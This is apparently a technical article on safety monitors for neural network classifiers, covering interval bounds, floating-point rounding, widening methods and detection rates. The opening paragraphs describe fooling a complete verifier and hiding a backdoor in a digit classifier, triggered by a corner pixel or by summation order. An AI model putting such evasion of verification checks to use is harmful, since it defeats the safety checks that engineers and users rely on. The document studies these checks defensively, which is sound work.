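Computers round after almost every operation, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In double precision (64 bits per number), $10^{20} + 2020 - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $10^{20} - 10^{20} + 2020$ gives 2020. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) builds a network around this effect. MIPVerify, a verifier that is exact in theory, missed the network's real behaviour with all three solvers tested. The paper also uses the effect to hide a backdoor in a digit classifier, where a bright pixel in the top left corner activates it.

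Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that a verifier's guarantee can fail even when nobody has sabotaged the network. They dimmed an image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust, then searched for tiny changes that made the deployed network misclassify it. They tried 64 images on five implementations of the same convolution, two for CPUs and three for GPUs. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a misclassified image that the verifier had ruled out. CROWN's looser bounds gave some protection, since it could not prove any of the borderline digit images robust. Jia and Rinard also got a false guarantee from CROWN, but only with a network they had designed for the purpose.

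*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes later attacks in which the execution environment, such as the order of summation or the precision, triggers the backdoor. A network can therefore pass a check on one machine and misbehave on another. *TAO* (2025) notes that deployed software gives varying results even without an attacker, because it reorders sums, merges operations and schedules work differently from run to run.

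For ordinary networks the errors are small. Murray searched for false certificates from a formally verified tool on three normally trained image classifiers. The search found them at Euclidean radii between $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$ in single precision (32 bits), and at radii up to $9 \times 10^{-3}$ in half precision (16 bits). At the radii normally used with these models, 0.141 to 0.3, it refuted no certificate for a test image. Murray then added huge constants, which cancel in exact arithmetic, to the last hidden layer. After this change the search refuted some certificates, including those for 7.9% of the certified CIFAR-10 images.

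Rounding can break even a plain monitor's guarantee. The training input that set $U_j$ produces exactly that value on the machine that built the monitor. If another chip adds the terms in a different order and returns a value $10^{-7}$ higher, the monitor warns on that training input. A robust monitor usually has enough margin at the training inputs to prevent this, but rounding can still cause warnings on inputs near the edge of the perturbation box. Loose IBP bounds often leave enough margin there too, while exact bounds leave none. A false alarm on a borderline input is much less serious than a false proof of robustness.

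### Outward rounding and safety margins

The standard remedy is outward rounding, in which the tool rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up (Tsao and Talbot, *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*). Few verifiers do this. PyRAT does on CPUs, but its GPU version relies on PyTorch, which gives no control over the rounding direction.

Outward rounding covers the tool's own errors. The bounds must also allow for the errors of the deployed network. For a neuron with $n$ inputs, standard error analysis limits the rounding error of the weighted sum to about

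$$n\,u\,\Big(\sum_i |w_i x_i| + |b|\Big)$$

for any order of addition, where $u$ is $2^{-24}$ in single precision and $2^{-11}$ in half precision. IBP can take the largest value of this expression over the input intervals and add it to the neuron's radius. With 320 inputs in single precision, the factor $n\,u$ is only 0.00002. With 3,072 inputs in half precision it is 1.5, and the bound becomes useless. Jia and Rinard warn that such an analysis also has to match the implementation, because faster convolution methods such as Winograd's make different errors.

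Murray measured the cost for GPUPoly, a graphics-processor version of DeepPoly. The table gives the share of test images that are both correctly classified and proved robust:

| Data set | Exact arithmetic assumed | Single-precision rounding included |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26% | 3.00% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.46% | 52.13% |
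| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.54% | 0.69% |

The right-hand column leaves out part of the rounding error. In double precision, no proofs were lost. A monitor would not lose proofs this way, but its intervals would widen.

A simpler fix is to widen every stored interval by a small safety margin. This restores the guarantee if the margin exceeds a proven upper bound on the rounding error. A margin chosen by experience guarantees nothing, because the rounding error can be much larger than expected. In Murray's altered networks, for example, the added constants increased it about a million times. Jia and Rinard reject the similar idea of verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999.

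One could instead verify the program that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight program verifiers on 912 problems. In the basic configuration, ESBMC solved 162 problems, the most of any verifier that gave no wrong answers. CBMC gave 371 correct answers but also 121 wrong ones.

Quantised networks, which compute with small integers, avoid much of the difficulty because integer sums are exact in any order as long as they do not overflow. Mistry, Saha and Biswas model this arithmetic bit by bit in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*. To benefit, an engineer must build the monitor from the quantised network itself, because quantising changes the neurons' values. If a neuron's values run from 0 to 50 and the deployed version stores them in 8 bits, rounding alone can move a value by 0.1,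 and errors from earlier layers add to that.

### Changes that void the guarantee

Pruning, which removes weights to make the network smaller, voids the guarantee, as does retraining any layer up to $k$. For a pruned or quantised version, differential verification offers an alternative to rebuilding the monitor. It bounds how far two networks' values can differ over a region of inputs. If the original and modified networks differ at neuron $j$ by at most $\eta_j$ throughout the perturbation box around every training input, widening the min-max monitor's interval for that neuron by $\eta_j$ at each end restores the guarantee. However, Murray notes that these methods assume exact arithmetic for both networks.

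Changed preprocessing is easier to overlook because the network stays the same. Hodge and colleagues describe a software module that calculates a temperature in Celsius when the rest of the system expects Fahrenheit. For a camera, a new resizing method or colour correction can make every image differ from how it would have looked in training. Scaling also changes the size of the disturbance that the radius covers. If preprocessing divides pixel values by 0.25, a radius of 0.03 at the network's input covers a brightness change of only 0.0075 in the original image.

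A new chip or software library can also change the rounding. After an update, an engineer can run the stored training images through the complete deployed system, including its preprocessing. Any warning proves that the guarantee no longer holds. If there are no warnings, the guarantee may still fail for perturbed versions of those images, which this test doesn't check.

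## How much detection power does the enlargement cost?

A robust monitor stores everything in a plain monitor built from the same layer, training data and clusters, and usually more. Every input that triggers the robust monitor therefore also triggers the plain one, so the enlargement can lower the false-alarm and detection rates but can't raise either. Lemma 1 doesn't limit the drop in detection, because it applies to inputs close to the training data, while detection mostly concerns inputs far from it.

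### Where the extra space comes from

Let $R(v)$ be the reachable set of a training input $v$, $B(v)$ the box that the computed bounds form around it, and $M$ the acceptance region of the finished min-max monitor. Then

$$\bigcup_v R(v) \;\subseteq\; \bigcup_v B(v) \;\subseteq\; M.$$

The guarantee requires $M$ to contain every reachable set, so that part of the enlargement is intended and shrinks only if the engineer accepts a smaller radius. The boxes $B(v)$ add space because the bounds are loose and because a reachable set is rarely a box. Merging the boxes into one adds the space between them. An engineer can reduce both additions without weakening the guarantee.

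In the small network from the earlier sections, we can work out all three parts by hand. With a radius of 0.1, the reachable set around the training input $a = (0.6, 0.2)$ is a square with an area of 0.16. Around the training input $b = (0.4, 0.4)$, it is a triangle with an area of 0.08, because the second ReLU outputs zero when $x_2$ exceeds $x_1$, and all such inputs map to the triangle's long side.

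| Part of the accepted area | IBP | Zonotope | Exact intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable sets | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Added by the bounds | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Added by merging into one box | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

(A plain monitor's box for these two inputs has an area of 0.16, all of it from merging, since two points have no area.)

Most of the unwanted area comes from the bounds when they are computed with IBP, but more of it comes from merging when they are computed with zonotopes. Replacing zonotopes with exact intervals gains nothing here, because the single merged box still covers the area that the tighter bounds would have cut off. Tighter bounds work best when combined with separate boxes.

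Merging adds no words to a pattern monitor, because its store is the union of the words for each training input. Its wasted space comes from the words themselves, which don't record how large the values are. With thresholds of zero, for example, even a plain pattern monitor built from $a$ accepts the input $(5, 0.2)$, whose feature vector is $(0.5, 9.1)$.

### Inputs that the small monitor misses

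Suppose $a$ is the only training input. The input $(0.42, 0.3)$ is 0.18 from $a$, outside the radius of 0.1. Its feature vector is $(0.7, -0.06)$ and its pattern is 10. Both monitors built with zonotopes warn on this input, but both built with IBP accept it.

The IBP box has four times the area of the exact box and is identical to the box that exact bounds would give for a radius of 0.2. An engineer who chose a tolerance of 0.1 would therefore get a monitor with a tolerance of 0.2.

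The damage to the pattern monitor is worse. If both inputs always lie between 0 and 1, the shares of this input square that each monitor accepts are:

| Monitor built from $a$ | Min-max box | Patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | only $a$ itself | 70% |
| Robust, zonotope | 4% | 70% |
| Robust, IBP | 16% | 100% |

Within the square, $m_1$ is never below 0.1, so its bit is always 1 and only $m_2$ can cause a warning. IBP leaves the bit for $m_2$ undecided, so the pattern monitor never gives a warning in the square, although the guarantee required it to accept only 4% of that area.

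With $b$ added to the training data, the input $(0.42, 0.3)$ lies within 0.1 of a training input, and every robust monitor has to accept it. The single IBP box now accepts inputs for three different reasons:

| Input | Distance to nearest training input | Why the IBP box accepts it | One zonotope box | Two zonotope boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.42, 0.3) | 0.10 | within the radius of $b$ | accepts | accept |
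| (0.78, 0.2) | 0.18 | loose bounds around $a$ | warns | warn |
| (0.35, 0.15) | 0.25 | merging | accepts | warn |

An engineer can sort a real monitor's misses in the same way. For each unfamiliar test image that passes without a warning, the engineer first checks whether it lies within $\Delta$ of a training input at layer $k_p$. If it does, no monitor with this guarantee could have caught it. If it doesn't, the engineer checks whether its feature vector lies inside the bounds of any single training input. If so, the bounds caused the miss, and if not, merging did. This requires keeping the bounds for every training input during testing, which takes about 19 megabytes in single precision for 60,000 inputs and forty neurons.

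A few of the misses counted against the bounds in this test occur because the network gives different inputs the same features at the monitored layer. The input $(0.1, 0.7)$ is 0.3 away from $b$, but the second ReLU is off for both, so they share the feature vector $(0.9, -0.1)$. Even a plain monitor therefore accepts this input, and only monitoring a different layer could help.

### How the loss grows with the radius

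A larger radius leaves more bits undecided, and each undecided bit doubles the number of words that a training input can add. If each of 60,000 training images had fifteen undecided bits out of forty, each could add up to 32,768 words. Together they could add about two billion, or 0.2% of the 1.1 trillion possible words. With 25 undecided bits each, the count would be two trillion, which is more than the total. The true number is lower because the images' words overlap, but a single training input with all forty bits undecided would add every possible word, and the monitor would never raise a warning. A neuron whose bit is undecided around every training input no longer contributes to detection.

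The number of words is only a rough guide to the lost detection power. Each added word differs from a training input's own word only in the undecided bits. As the enlargement grows, the monitor will therefore first miss unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data in most neurons, while inputs with a completely different pattern may keep triggering warnings for much longer.

A single min-max box has a different weakness because it takes each limit from the most extreme bound in the data set, so one training input with wide bounds sets the limit for all the others. IBP's intervals are 0.8 wide around $a$ but only 0.6 wide around $b$, where the second ReLU is off for part of its input range. A ReLU that is certain to be off outputs zero and adds no width to the bounds, so training inputs that switch on many neurons tend to get the widest bounds.

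This weakness also makes the box cheap to repair. A box over forty neurons has eighty limits, so at most eighty training inputs need to account for them at any one time. One can compute tighter bounds for those inputs, then for whichever inputs take their place, and stop once every limit comes from a tightened bound. The result is the same box as if one had tightened the bounds for all the training inputs. (Cheng's paper does not use this shortcut, and in a bad case it could still reach most of the data set.)

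The detection power lost by widening the box depends on how many neurons would have triggered a warning. Suppose, for simplicity, that an unfamiliar input has a 5% chance of falling outside the stored interval at each of forty neurons, independently of the others. The monitor then warns with probability $1 - 0.95^{40}$, or 87%. If wider intervals reduce the 5% to 1%, the probability falls to 33%. Real neurons depend on one another, so the actual figures will differ, but a modest change at each neuron can add up to a large loss of detection power.

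At a large enough radius, the monitor never warns. In the small network with inputs between 0 and 1, the farthest input from $a$ is 0.8 away, so a radius of 0.8 rules out any warning. A monitor with an exact box stops warning only at that radius, while one with the IBP box stops at 0.6.

### What no construction can avoid

Any monitor with this guarantee gives no warning on harmful inputs that lie within $\Delta$ of the training data. Such inputs can come from an attack or arise by accident. Suppose the radius is 0.03 at the pixels, about seven grey levels out of 255, and the training data contain an image of an empty road at night. A dark obstacle on that road might differ from the background by no more than seven grey levels. If the rest of the image is also that close to the training image, the monitor cannot give a warning. Tighter bounds and more boxes don't change this, and a larger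 radius also rules out warnings for obstacles with more contrast.

### Empty corners and separate boxes

Even in plain monitors, the space added by merging can be dangerous. In 2022 work on testing monitors, Cheng and colleagues looked at the corners of a box, where every neuron is close to one end of its interval. A box over $d$ neurons has $2^d$ corners, and a training input can occupy at most one of them if the corners don't overlap. With forty neurons and 60,000 training images, nearly all of the 1.1 trillion corners are therefore empty.

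Cheng and colleagues picked 1,000 empty corners of a digit classifier's box and sampled ten feature vectors from each. The network gave confident answers for many of these vectors, even though no training image had produced similar features. Altered images can also reach such corners. The researchers changed images by gradient descent until their features landed in chosen corners, and the network read one altered "1" as a "4". Reaching the corners became harder when they were defined more narrowly. Bound propagation enlarges the box, so it adds to a region where the network can already be confidently wrong.

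Clustering removes much of this space. To measure how much, *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* divides the single box into a grid and counts the cells that the smaller boxes touch. In an example with five points in two clusters, the smaller boxes touch 7 of 25 cells. The same count would work with robust boxes, and if they touched nearly all the cells, clustering would no longer help.

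More boxes improve detection on some datasets but not others. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, varied the number of boxes per class. They replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a count of the intervals an input falls outside in the nearest box of its predicted class. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one (50% is chance). On CIFAR-10, more boxes improved detection. On CIFAR-100, which has fewer images per class, more boxes made the monitor slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar images similar to the training classes. Yahiaoui and colleagues attribute this to noise, because the minimum and maximum of a small cluster depend on a few images.

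Complete linkage was the best clustering method. It merges clusters based on the distance between their two farthest points, which keeps them compact. The k-means method that Henzinger and colleagues used did worse. With single linkage, which uses the distance between the two closest points and often produces long chains, the number of boxes made almost no difference.

Yahiaoui and colleagues did not use bound propagation. Robust bounds might suit small clusters well, since they add a margin around the few images that set each box's limits. But they might also make the boxes overlap so much that the clustering achieves little, as happens with IBP in the small network.

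Monitoring an earlier layer is another way to keep the bounds tight, since they loosen with every layer they pass through. In the 2026 experiments, adding earlier layers to the one just before the output raised AUROC on clearly different images from 92.5% to 95.5% for CIFAR-10 and from 83.5% to about 90% for CIFAR-100. For images similar to the training classes, adding them made little difference on CIFAR-10 and lowered AUROC from 79.6% to 76.2% on CIFAR-100. An earlier layer could therefore suit a robust monitor meant to catch gross changes, but probably not one meant to catch subtle changes.

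### The race-track experiment

Cheng measured the effect of robust construction once, in what he calls a preliminary evaluation with the waypoint network. To test detection, he created scenes that were not in the training data, with darkness, a construction site or ice on the track. In the best case, a plain monitor raised false alarms on 0.62% of images from inside the ODD and warned on the unfamiliar scenes at a "substantially higher rate". Robust monitors with bounds from IBP reduced the false-alarm rate to 0.125%, while the detection rate stayed "roughly the same".

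At ten images a second, this would reduce false alarms from an average of one every 16 seconds to one every 80 seconds. This is a large improvement, but the alarms would still be too frequent for a car that slows down at each one.

Cheng does not report how many images he tested. The percentages would fit 800 images with five false alarms before the change and one after it, or any multiple of these numbers. If the counts were five and one, and the alarms were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the true reduction would run from 28% to over 99%. The words "optimal case" suggest that Cheng tried several monitors and reported the best. If he chose it on the same images, its reported false-alarm rate is probably lower than it would be on new ones.

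Cheng also does not state $\Delta$ or $k_p$, so nobody can tell what guarantee the robust monitor provided or repeat the test. He doesn't give the position or size of the monitored layer, or say whether the monitor stored boxes or patterns. He includes no table of detection rates, either overall or for each scene, so "roughly the same" could mean a loss of half a percentage point or of five.

The choice of scenes probably made detection easy to preserve. Darkness changes almost every pixel, and ice or a construction site can change a large part of the image. If such scenes produce feature vectors far outside the box, a slightly larger box will still exclude them. Detection should fall first for subtler departures from the ODD. *LoRA-BAM* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern for a monitor of a language model trained on medical questions, with boxes widened using standard deviations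 instead of bound propagation. Between the narrowest and widest settings, detection fell from 92% to 55% for questions about law, but from 84% to 22% for questions about anatomy, which are much closer to the training data.

Cheng also found that some monitors with no false alarms hardly ever warned. The paper does not report whether these were plain or robust monitors, or which settings produced them. Too large a radius or too many undecided bits would have this effect, as in the small network, where the pattern monitor built with IBP at a radius of 0.1 never warned. A false-alarm rate of zero is therefore not evidence of a good monitor unless the detection rate is reported with it.

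### No second test

Nobody appears to have published another evaluation of the robust monitor since 2021. The 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues cites the method only for its encoding with several bits per neuron and reports no new results for it. Wu and colleagues, who include Cheng, widened their boxes without computing any bounds.

The missing test could be run with existing tools. *Monitizer* (2024) describes an open-source program for comparing monitors, which includes 19 monitors, 9 data sets and 15 networks. Users can add their own monitor with a few lines of Python, and the program tunes its settings for a chosen objective. For a robust monitor, the settings to tune would be the radius and the two layers. The objective would have to include the detection rate, because otherwise the program could eliminate false alarms simply by choosing settings that make the monitor never warn.

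## Is bound propagation better than simply widening the monitor?

Widening a monitor in any way can cut false alarms, even if the method takes no account of how the network works. The improvement on Cheng's race track therefore doesn't show that the bounds were responsible. Several other ways of widening a monitor take less work, and most need a few lines of code.

### Accepting nearby patterns

In their 2018 paper on pattern monitors, Cheng and colleagues widen the store by Hamming distance, the number of bits in which two words differ. At distance 1, the monitor also accepts every word that differs from a stored word in one bit. Repeating the step gives distance 2, and so on. A decision diagram makes this easy. For the stored word 001, it lets one bit at a time take either value, which adds the patterns –01, 0–1 and 00–.

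The distance was chosen by raising it gradually and checking how many of the warnings on validation images were for images the network had misclassified.

| Data | Distance | Images that trigger a warning | Share of warnings on misclassified images | Misclassified images caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 82 |
| Digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 44 |
| Digits | 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 19 |
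| Traffic signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% | 8 |
| Traffic signs | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% | 7 |
| Traffic signs | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% | 7 |
| Traffic signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% | 6 |

(The last column is a calculation from the percentages, which fit 10,000 digit images and 240 traffic-sign images.)

A warning is more likely to indicate an error as the distance grows, but on the digits the monitor also missed many more errors. The network misclassified 119 digits, and the monitor caught 82 of these errors at distance 0 but only 19 at distance 2. The tradeoff was much better on the traffic signs, where warnings on correctly classified images fell from 71 to 5 and the monitor still caught six of the eight errors it had caught before. These numbers are small, and neither test included images of unfamiliar objects, so the results don't establish a detection rate.

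With forty neurons, distance 2 expands each stored word into 821 words. A robust pattern with ten undecided bits covers a similar number, 1,024, but they are different words. The Hamming monitor accepts flips in at most two neurons, which can be any of the forty, even those far from their thresholds, whereas the robust monitor accepts any combination of flips among the ten neurons with undecided bits and none elsewhere.

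Bound propagation can also certify a Hamming monitor, though Cheng's paper doesn't mention this. If the bounds leave at most $\kappa$ bits undecided around every training input, any word that a permitted perturbation can produce differs from the recorded word in at most $\kappa$ places. A Hamming monitor with distance $\kappa$ therefore has the guarantee of Lemma 1.

### Wider boxes

The simplest way to widen a min-max monitor is to add a fixed buffer. In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues subtract a small constant $\delta$ from every recorded minimum and add it to every maximum. Henzinger and colleagues instead scale each box about its centre. For every test image outside the boxes, they calculate how much larger a box would have to be to include it, so a single run covers all box sizes.

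On handwritten digits with five known and five unknown classes, enlarging the boxes by 0.09, or 9%, removed every false alarm. But that figure came from the same images it was tested on, so a few false alarms would probably remain on new ones. For traffic signs, where each class had fewer than 1,000 training images, all boxes were enlarged by 10% after construction.

Neither rule accounts for how strongly each neuron reacts to a perturbation, though this doesn't always matter. In the small network from the earlier sections, the plain box for the training inputs $a$ and $b$ is $[0.5, 0.9]$ by $[-0.1, 0.3]$. A buffer of 0.2 widens it to $[0.3, 1.1]$ by $[-0.3, 0.5]$, the same robust box that zonotopes give for a radius of 0.1. IBP gives a larger box, so the buffer does better than IBP here. The buffer works because the two neurons happen to be equally sensitive.

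If we multiply $m_2$ by ten and divide the weights applied to it by ten, the network's answers stay the same. But the buffer has to grow to 2 to give the same protection, which widens the interval for $m_1$ to $[-1.5, 2.9]$. For inputs between 0 and 1, $m_1$ lies between 0.1 and 2.1, so it can no longer cause a warning. Zonotope bounds would still give $[0.3, 1.1]$ for $m_1$.

Scaling handles this case because it widens each interval in proportion to its recorded width. It works poorly when that width doesn't reflect how sensitive the neuron is. A neuron that separates trucks from pedestrians may have a wide recorded interval but barely react to light. A neuron that reacts strongly to light has a narrow interval if all the training images were taken at the same hour of the day, and scaling then widens it too little. If a neuron's value never varied in training, scaling doesn't widen its interval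 at all.

Bound propagation is better in principle because it widens each neuron's range by the worst-case change in that neuron's activation. But interval bound propagation (IBP) overestimates this change, and by a different factor for each neuron. After several layers, the widths may depend more on the size of the weights than on how sensitive the neurons are.

An engineer can also use the repeated recordings that can supply a perturbation radius to measure how far each monitored neuron's value moves, then widen that neuron's interval by the same amount. This takes little extra work and seems the most serious alternative to bound propagation, but nobody appears to have compared the two in tests.

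### Tolerating a few violations

A monitor can also keep its intervals narrow and warn only when several neurons have values outside them. *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach. For each class and neuron, it computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the training values and uses the interval from $\mu - 2\sigma$ to $\mu + 2\sigma$. The monitor warns if too few neurons have values inside their intervals.

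The voting is essential for limiting false alarms. If forty neurons were independent and normally distributed, 84% of familiar inputs would have at least one value outside its interval. Tolerating up to five violations would reduce the false-alarm rate to about 1%. Real neurons are neither independent nor exactly normal, and the tutorial recommends Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution. It guarantees only that at least 75% of values lie within two standard deviations of the mean, compared with 95% for a normal distribution.

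This monitor's intervals can exclude values that occurred in training, so it may warn even on a training input, which a plain min-max monitor never does.

Hashemi and colleagues compared it with the box monitor on four data sets. They tuned the votes so that both monitors had similar false-alarm rates, and its detection was mostly as good or better, and clearly better on CIFAR-10. However, they define the false-alarm rate as the share of all warnings that are false, which makes the comparison less fair than it looks. If one warning in ten is false for both monitors on a set of 1,000 familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar images, a monitor that detects 500 of the unfamiliar images raises about 56 false alarms, while one that detects 800 raises about 89 and so disturbs the driver more often.

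In single-layer tests on handwritten digits, monitoring the fifth of the network's eight layers detected 44.6% of the unfamiliar images, and monitoring the eighth detected 73.5%. This matters for robust monitors because bounds propagated from the pixels are loosest near the output, whereas simple widening works equally well at any layer.

### Scores instead of a verdict

Each widening rule above amounts to a threshold on some score. A buffer accepts an input if no neuron lies more than $\delta$ outside its interval, and a tolerance accepts it if no more than a given number of neurons do. Yahiaoui and colleagues keep the score and let the user choose the threshold.

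Besides the count of violated intervals, they test a score that adds up how far each neuron lies outside its interval. Because the network may predict the wrong class, a further version computes the score for every class and averages the results, weighted by the network's probability for each class. The table compares the AUROC, in per cent, of this averaged version of the count with that of the best of the other methods they list.

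| Familiar data | Clearly different images: boxes | Best other method | Similar images: boxes | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.5 | 93.5 | 90.7 | 90.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.7 | 82.9 | 80.0 | 81.3 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 94.8 | 94.0 | 83.6 | 84.8 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 95.1 | 96.5 | 78.6 | 81.4 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes, Swin transformer | 93.0 | 93.2 | 83.0 | 79.0 |

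These results are strong for a method as crude as a set of boxes, and they require no bounds. But a monitor with a good AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to use in a car. When the threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images, the CIFAR-10 monitor also warns on 20% of familiar images if the unfamiliar ones are clearly different, and on 34% if they are similar to the familiar ones.

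None of the compared methods uses bound propagation, though the two ideas would combine well. If the monitor measures the score from robust boxes, any input within $\Delta$ of a training input scores zero for the class under which the monitor stored that training input's bounds. The guarantee therefore holds at every threshold when all classes share a single set of boxes, but it can fail when the score is averaged over classes, because the boxes of the other classes may add to it.

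### Sampling perturbations instead of bounding them

Adding more inputs, either held-out images or altered copies of the training images, also enlarges a monitor. Henzinger and colleagues added the test images of the known classes to their monitor. This necessarily eliminated false alarms on those images, and detection of the unknown classes often barely changed. Cheng found enlargement with validation data insufficient on the race track, but gives no figures and doesn't make clear whether this meant adding the images to the monitor or using them to tune a Hamming distance.

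Adding perturbed copies of the training images comes closer to bound propagation. This method generates many copies of each image within the perturbation radius and stores the activations they produce. Every stored value is reachable, so the stored range lies inside the range that a guarantee would have to cover.

The range found by adding random noise lies far inside the worst-case bounds. For a neuron that adds up 784 pixels with weights of equal size, the worst case occurs when every pixel moves by the full $\Delta$ in the direction that raises the sum. If the pixels instead move at random, most of the changes cancel, and the largest shift among 1,000 random perturbations is typically about 7% of the worst case. Uniform brightening reaches the full worst case if the weights all share a sign. A monitor enlarged with random noise could therefore still raise false alarms when the light changes,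 and enlarging it with brightened and darkened copies of the images would work better.

A directed search does better than random sampling, although it still can't prove what the worst case is. For each neuron, it follows the gradient to push the value as high as possible and then as low as possible, so forty neurons require eighty searches per image.

Computed bounds err in the other direction. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) found bounds over every possible image too loose to be useful, because verification always turned up counterexamples unlike anything a camera would record, such as images without texture. They therefore used the ranges recorded on the training data. A robust monitor falls between these two approaches because it computes bounds only for images close to a training image.

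Running both a search and bound propagation shows how loose the bounds are. Around $a$ in the small network, testing the four corners of the permitted square gives $[0.3, 0.7]$ for $m_1$. IBP gives $[0.1, 0.9]$, so up to half of its width is unnecessary. Zonotopes also give $[0.3, 0.7]$, which proves this interval is exact.

The same method can bound how much detection is lost to loose bounds. We can build one min-max monitor from searched values and another from computed bounds, with the same radius and clusters. A monitor with exact intervals would contain the first and lie inside the second, so its detection rate must fall between theirs. If the two rates differ by half a percentage point, tighter bounds can recover no more than that, but if they differ by twenty points, it may be worth spending days on α-CROWN.

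### When the simple methods are enough

Simple widening is easier to tune. An engineer can set its one parameter, the scaling factor, directly from the false-alarm rate on fresh validation images from the operating conditions, and one pass over those images gives the rate for every scaling factor. A robust monitor also has a tunable radius, but each new value requires another round of bound computations.

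The simple methods also need only the activations, not the weights, so they work on a compiled network from a supplier as long as it exposes a hidden layer. They run on networks of any size with any type of layer.

Monitors widened by a tuned buffer lack the guarantee around the training inputs. At the radii usual in robustness research, that guarantee covers almost none of the new images in the standard data sets, so an engineer who only wants fewer false alarms on new images gives up little by choosing a tuned buffer. If the guarantee is required, for instance because a safety argument depends on it, tuning on data cannot supply it. The engineer can still use a widened monitor and check it with bound propagation, because a buffered box has the guarantee if it contains the robust box.

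### The comparison that is missing

Nobody appears to have compared a robust monitor with a simply widened one on the same network and the same unfamiliar data, at equal false-alarm rates. Detection rates mean little when false-alarm rates differ. In one *Monitizer* test, the Gaussian monitor caught 99% of the CIFAR-10 photographs shown to a digit network, and the box monitor caught none. But the Gaussian monitor warned on 29% of ordinary digits, against 9% for the box monitor.

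For driving, the shared false-alarm rate would have to be far lower, perhaps one false alarm in 1,000 images. Measuring a rate that low takes a lot of data. At that rate, 10,000 independent images would produce about ten false alarms on average, and a count of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about half to almost twice the target.

Hamming distance changes only in whole steps, so one would tune the other pattern monitors to match the rate at each step. The box monitors would include boxes widened by a fixed buffer, by scaling, and by each neuron's measured shift, as well as robust boxes built with IBP and with tighter bounds. All the monitors should use the same layer and training images.

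The choice of test data can also change the ranking. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, compared six monitors in 54 scenarios. The plain box monitor caught the largest share of the network's errors, but not of unfamiliar inputs. Leaving out misclassified training images when building the box raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. A robust monitor built from all the training data would add a margin around those images, so the comparison should leave them out for every monitor. It should also count both the unfamiliar inputs and the network errors that each monitor catches.

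## Can training the network recover detection power?

Instead of computing tighter bounds for a finished network, one can train the network so that cheap bounds are already tight. Two networks can compute the same values and still give very different intervals. Take this variant of the small network from the earlier sections:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2),$$
$$m_1 = 2h_2 + 0.1, \qquad m_2 = 2h_1 - 0.9.$$

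This network produces the same feature vectors as the original network for every input with $x_1 \ge x_2 \ge 0$. Around $a = (0.6, 0.2)$ with a radius of 0.1, interval bound propagation (IBP) gives the intervals $[0.3, 0.7]$ and $[0.1, 0.5]$. These are the exact ranges, and they are half as wide as IBP's intervals for the original. A pattern monitor built from these intervals stores only the pattern 11, without the pattern 10 that IBP added for the original.

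The variant's intervals are exact because each input reaches each monitored neuron by at most one path, so no contributions can cancel. This restriction also makes the variant less flexible. Its feature vectors differ from the original's where $x_2$ exceeds $x_1$, and the network would make more mistakes if the task depended on the original vectors there.

Cheng called for networks with "better monitorability". Certified training, which puts the bounds into the training loss, is a well-studied way to get networks with tight bounds, although researchers developed it to prove that classifiers resist attacks.

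### Training against interval bounds

Gowal and colleagues train with the loss

$$L = \kappa\,\ell(z, y) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z, y),$$

where $y$ is the correct class, $z$ holds the network's scores for all the classes, and $\ell$ is the usual classification loss. The second term uses the worst-case scores $\hat z$. These combine the lower bound on the correct class's score with the upper bounds on all the others, as IBP computes them for a given radius. Wide intervals make $\hat z$ look like a misclassification and raise the loss, so training moves the weights towards values that give narrow intervals.

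The radius starts at zero and grows slowly, because the bounds of an untrained network are far too loose to start with the full radius. Meanwhile, $\kappa$ falls from 1 to 0.5. On a small digit network, one pass over the training data took 3.5 seconds instead of 1.5.

Gowal and colleagues checked how tight the bounds had become by comparing the error rate that IBP alone could guarantee with the rate that a slow, exact solver could guarantee. On handwritten digits at a radius of 0.3, the two rates were 8.21% and 8.05%. On CIFAR-10 they were 68.44% and 67.96% at a radius of 8/255, but 55.88% and 49.98% at 2/255, so IBP was still noticeably loose at the smaller radius. The high tightness that Mao and colleagues measured on networks trained with IBP is further evidence that this training tightens the bounds.

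A robust monitor on such a network should mistakenly accept far fewer inputs. But these experiments measured accuracy and the tightness of the bounds at the output, not a monitor's detection rate, so the benefit for monitors is an inference.

### Getting the monitored layer tight

The loss depends on the intervals of the class scores, but a monitor stores the intervals of a hidden layer. A hidden neuron with little influence on the scores can keep a wide interval, because narrowing it would hardly lower the loss. Two existing methods are better suited to monitors.

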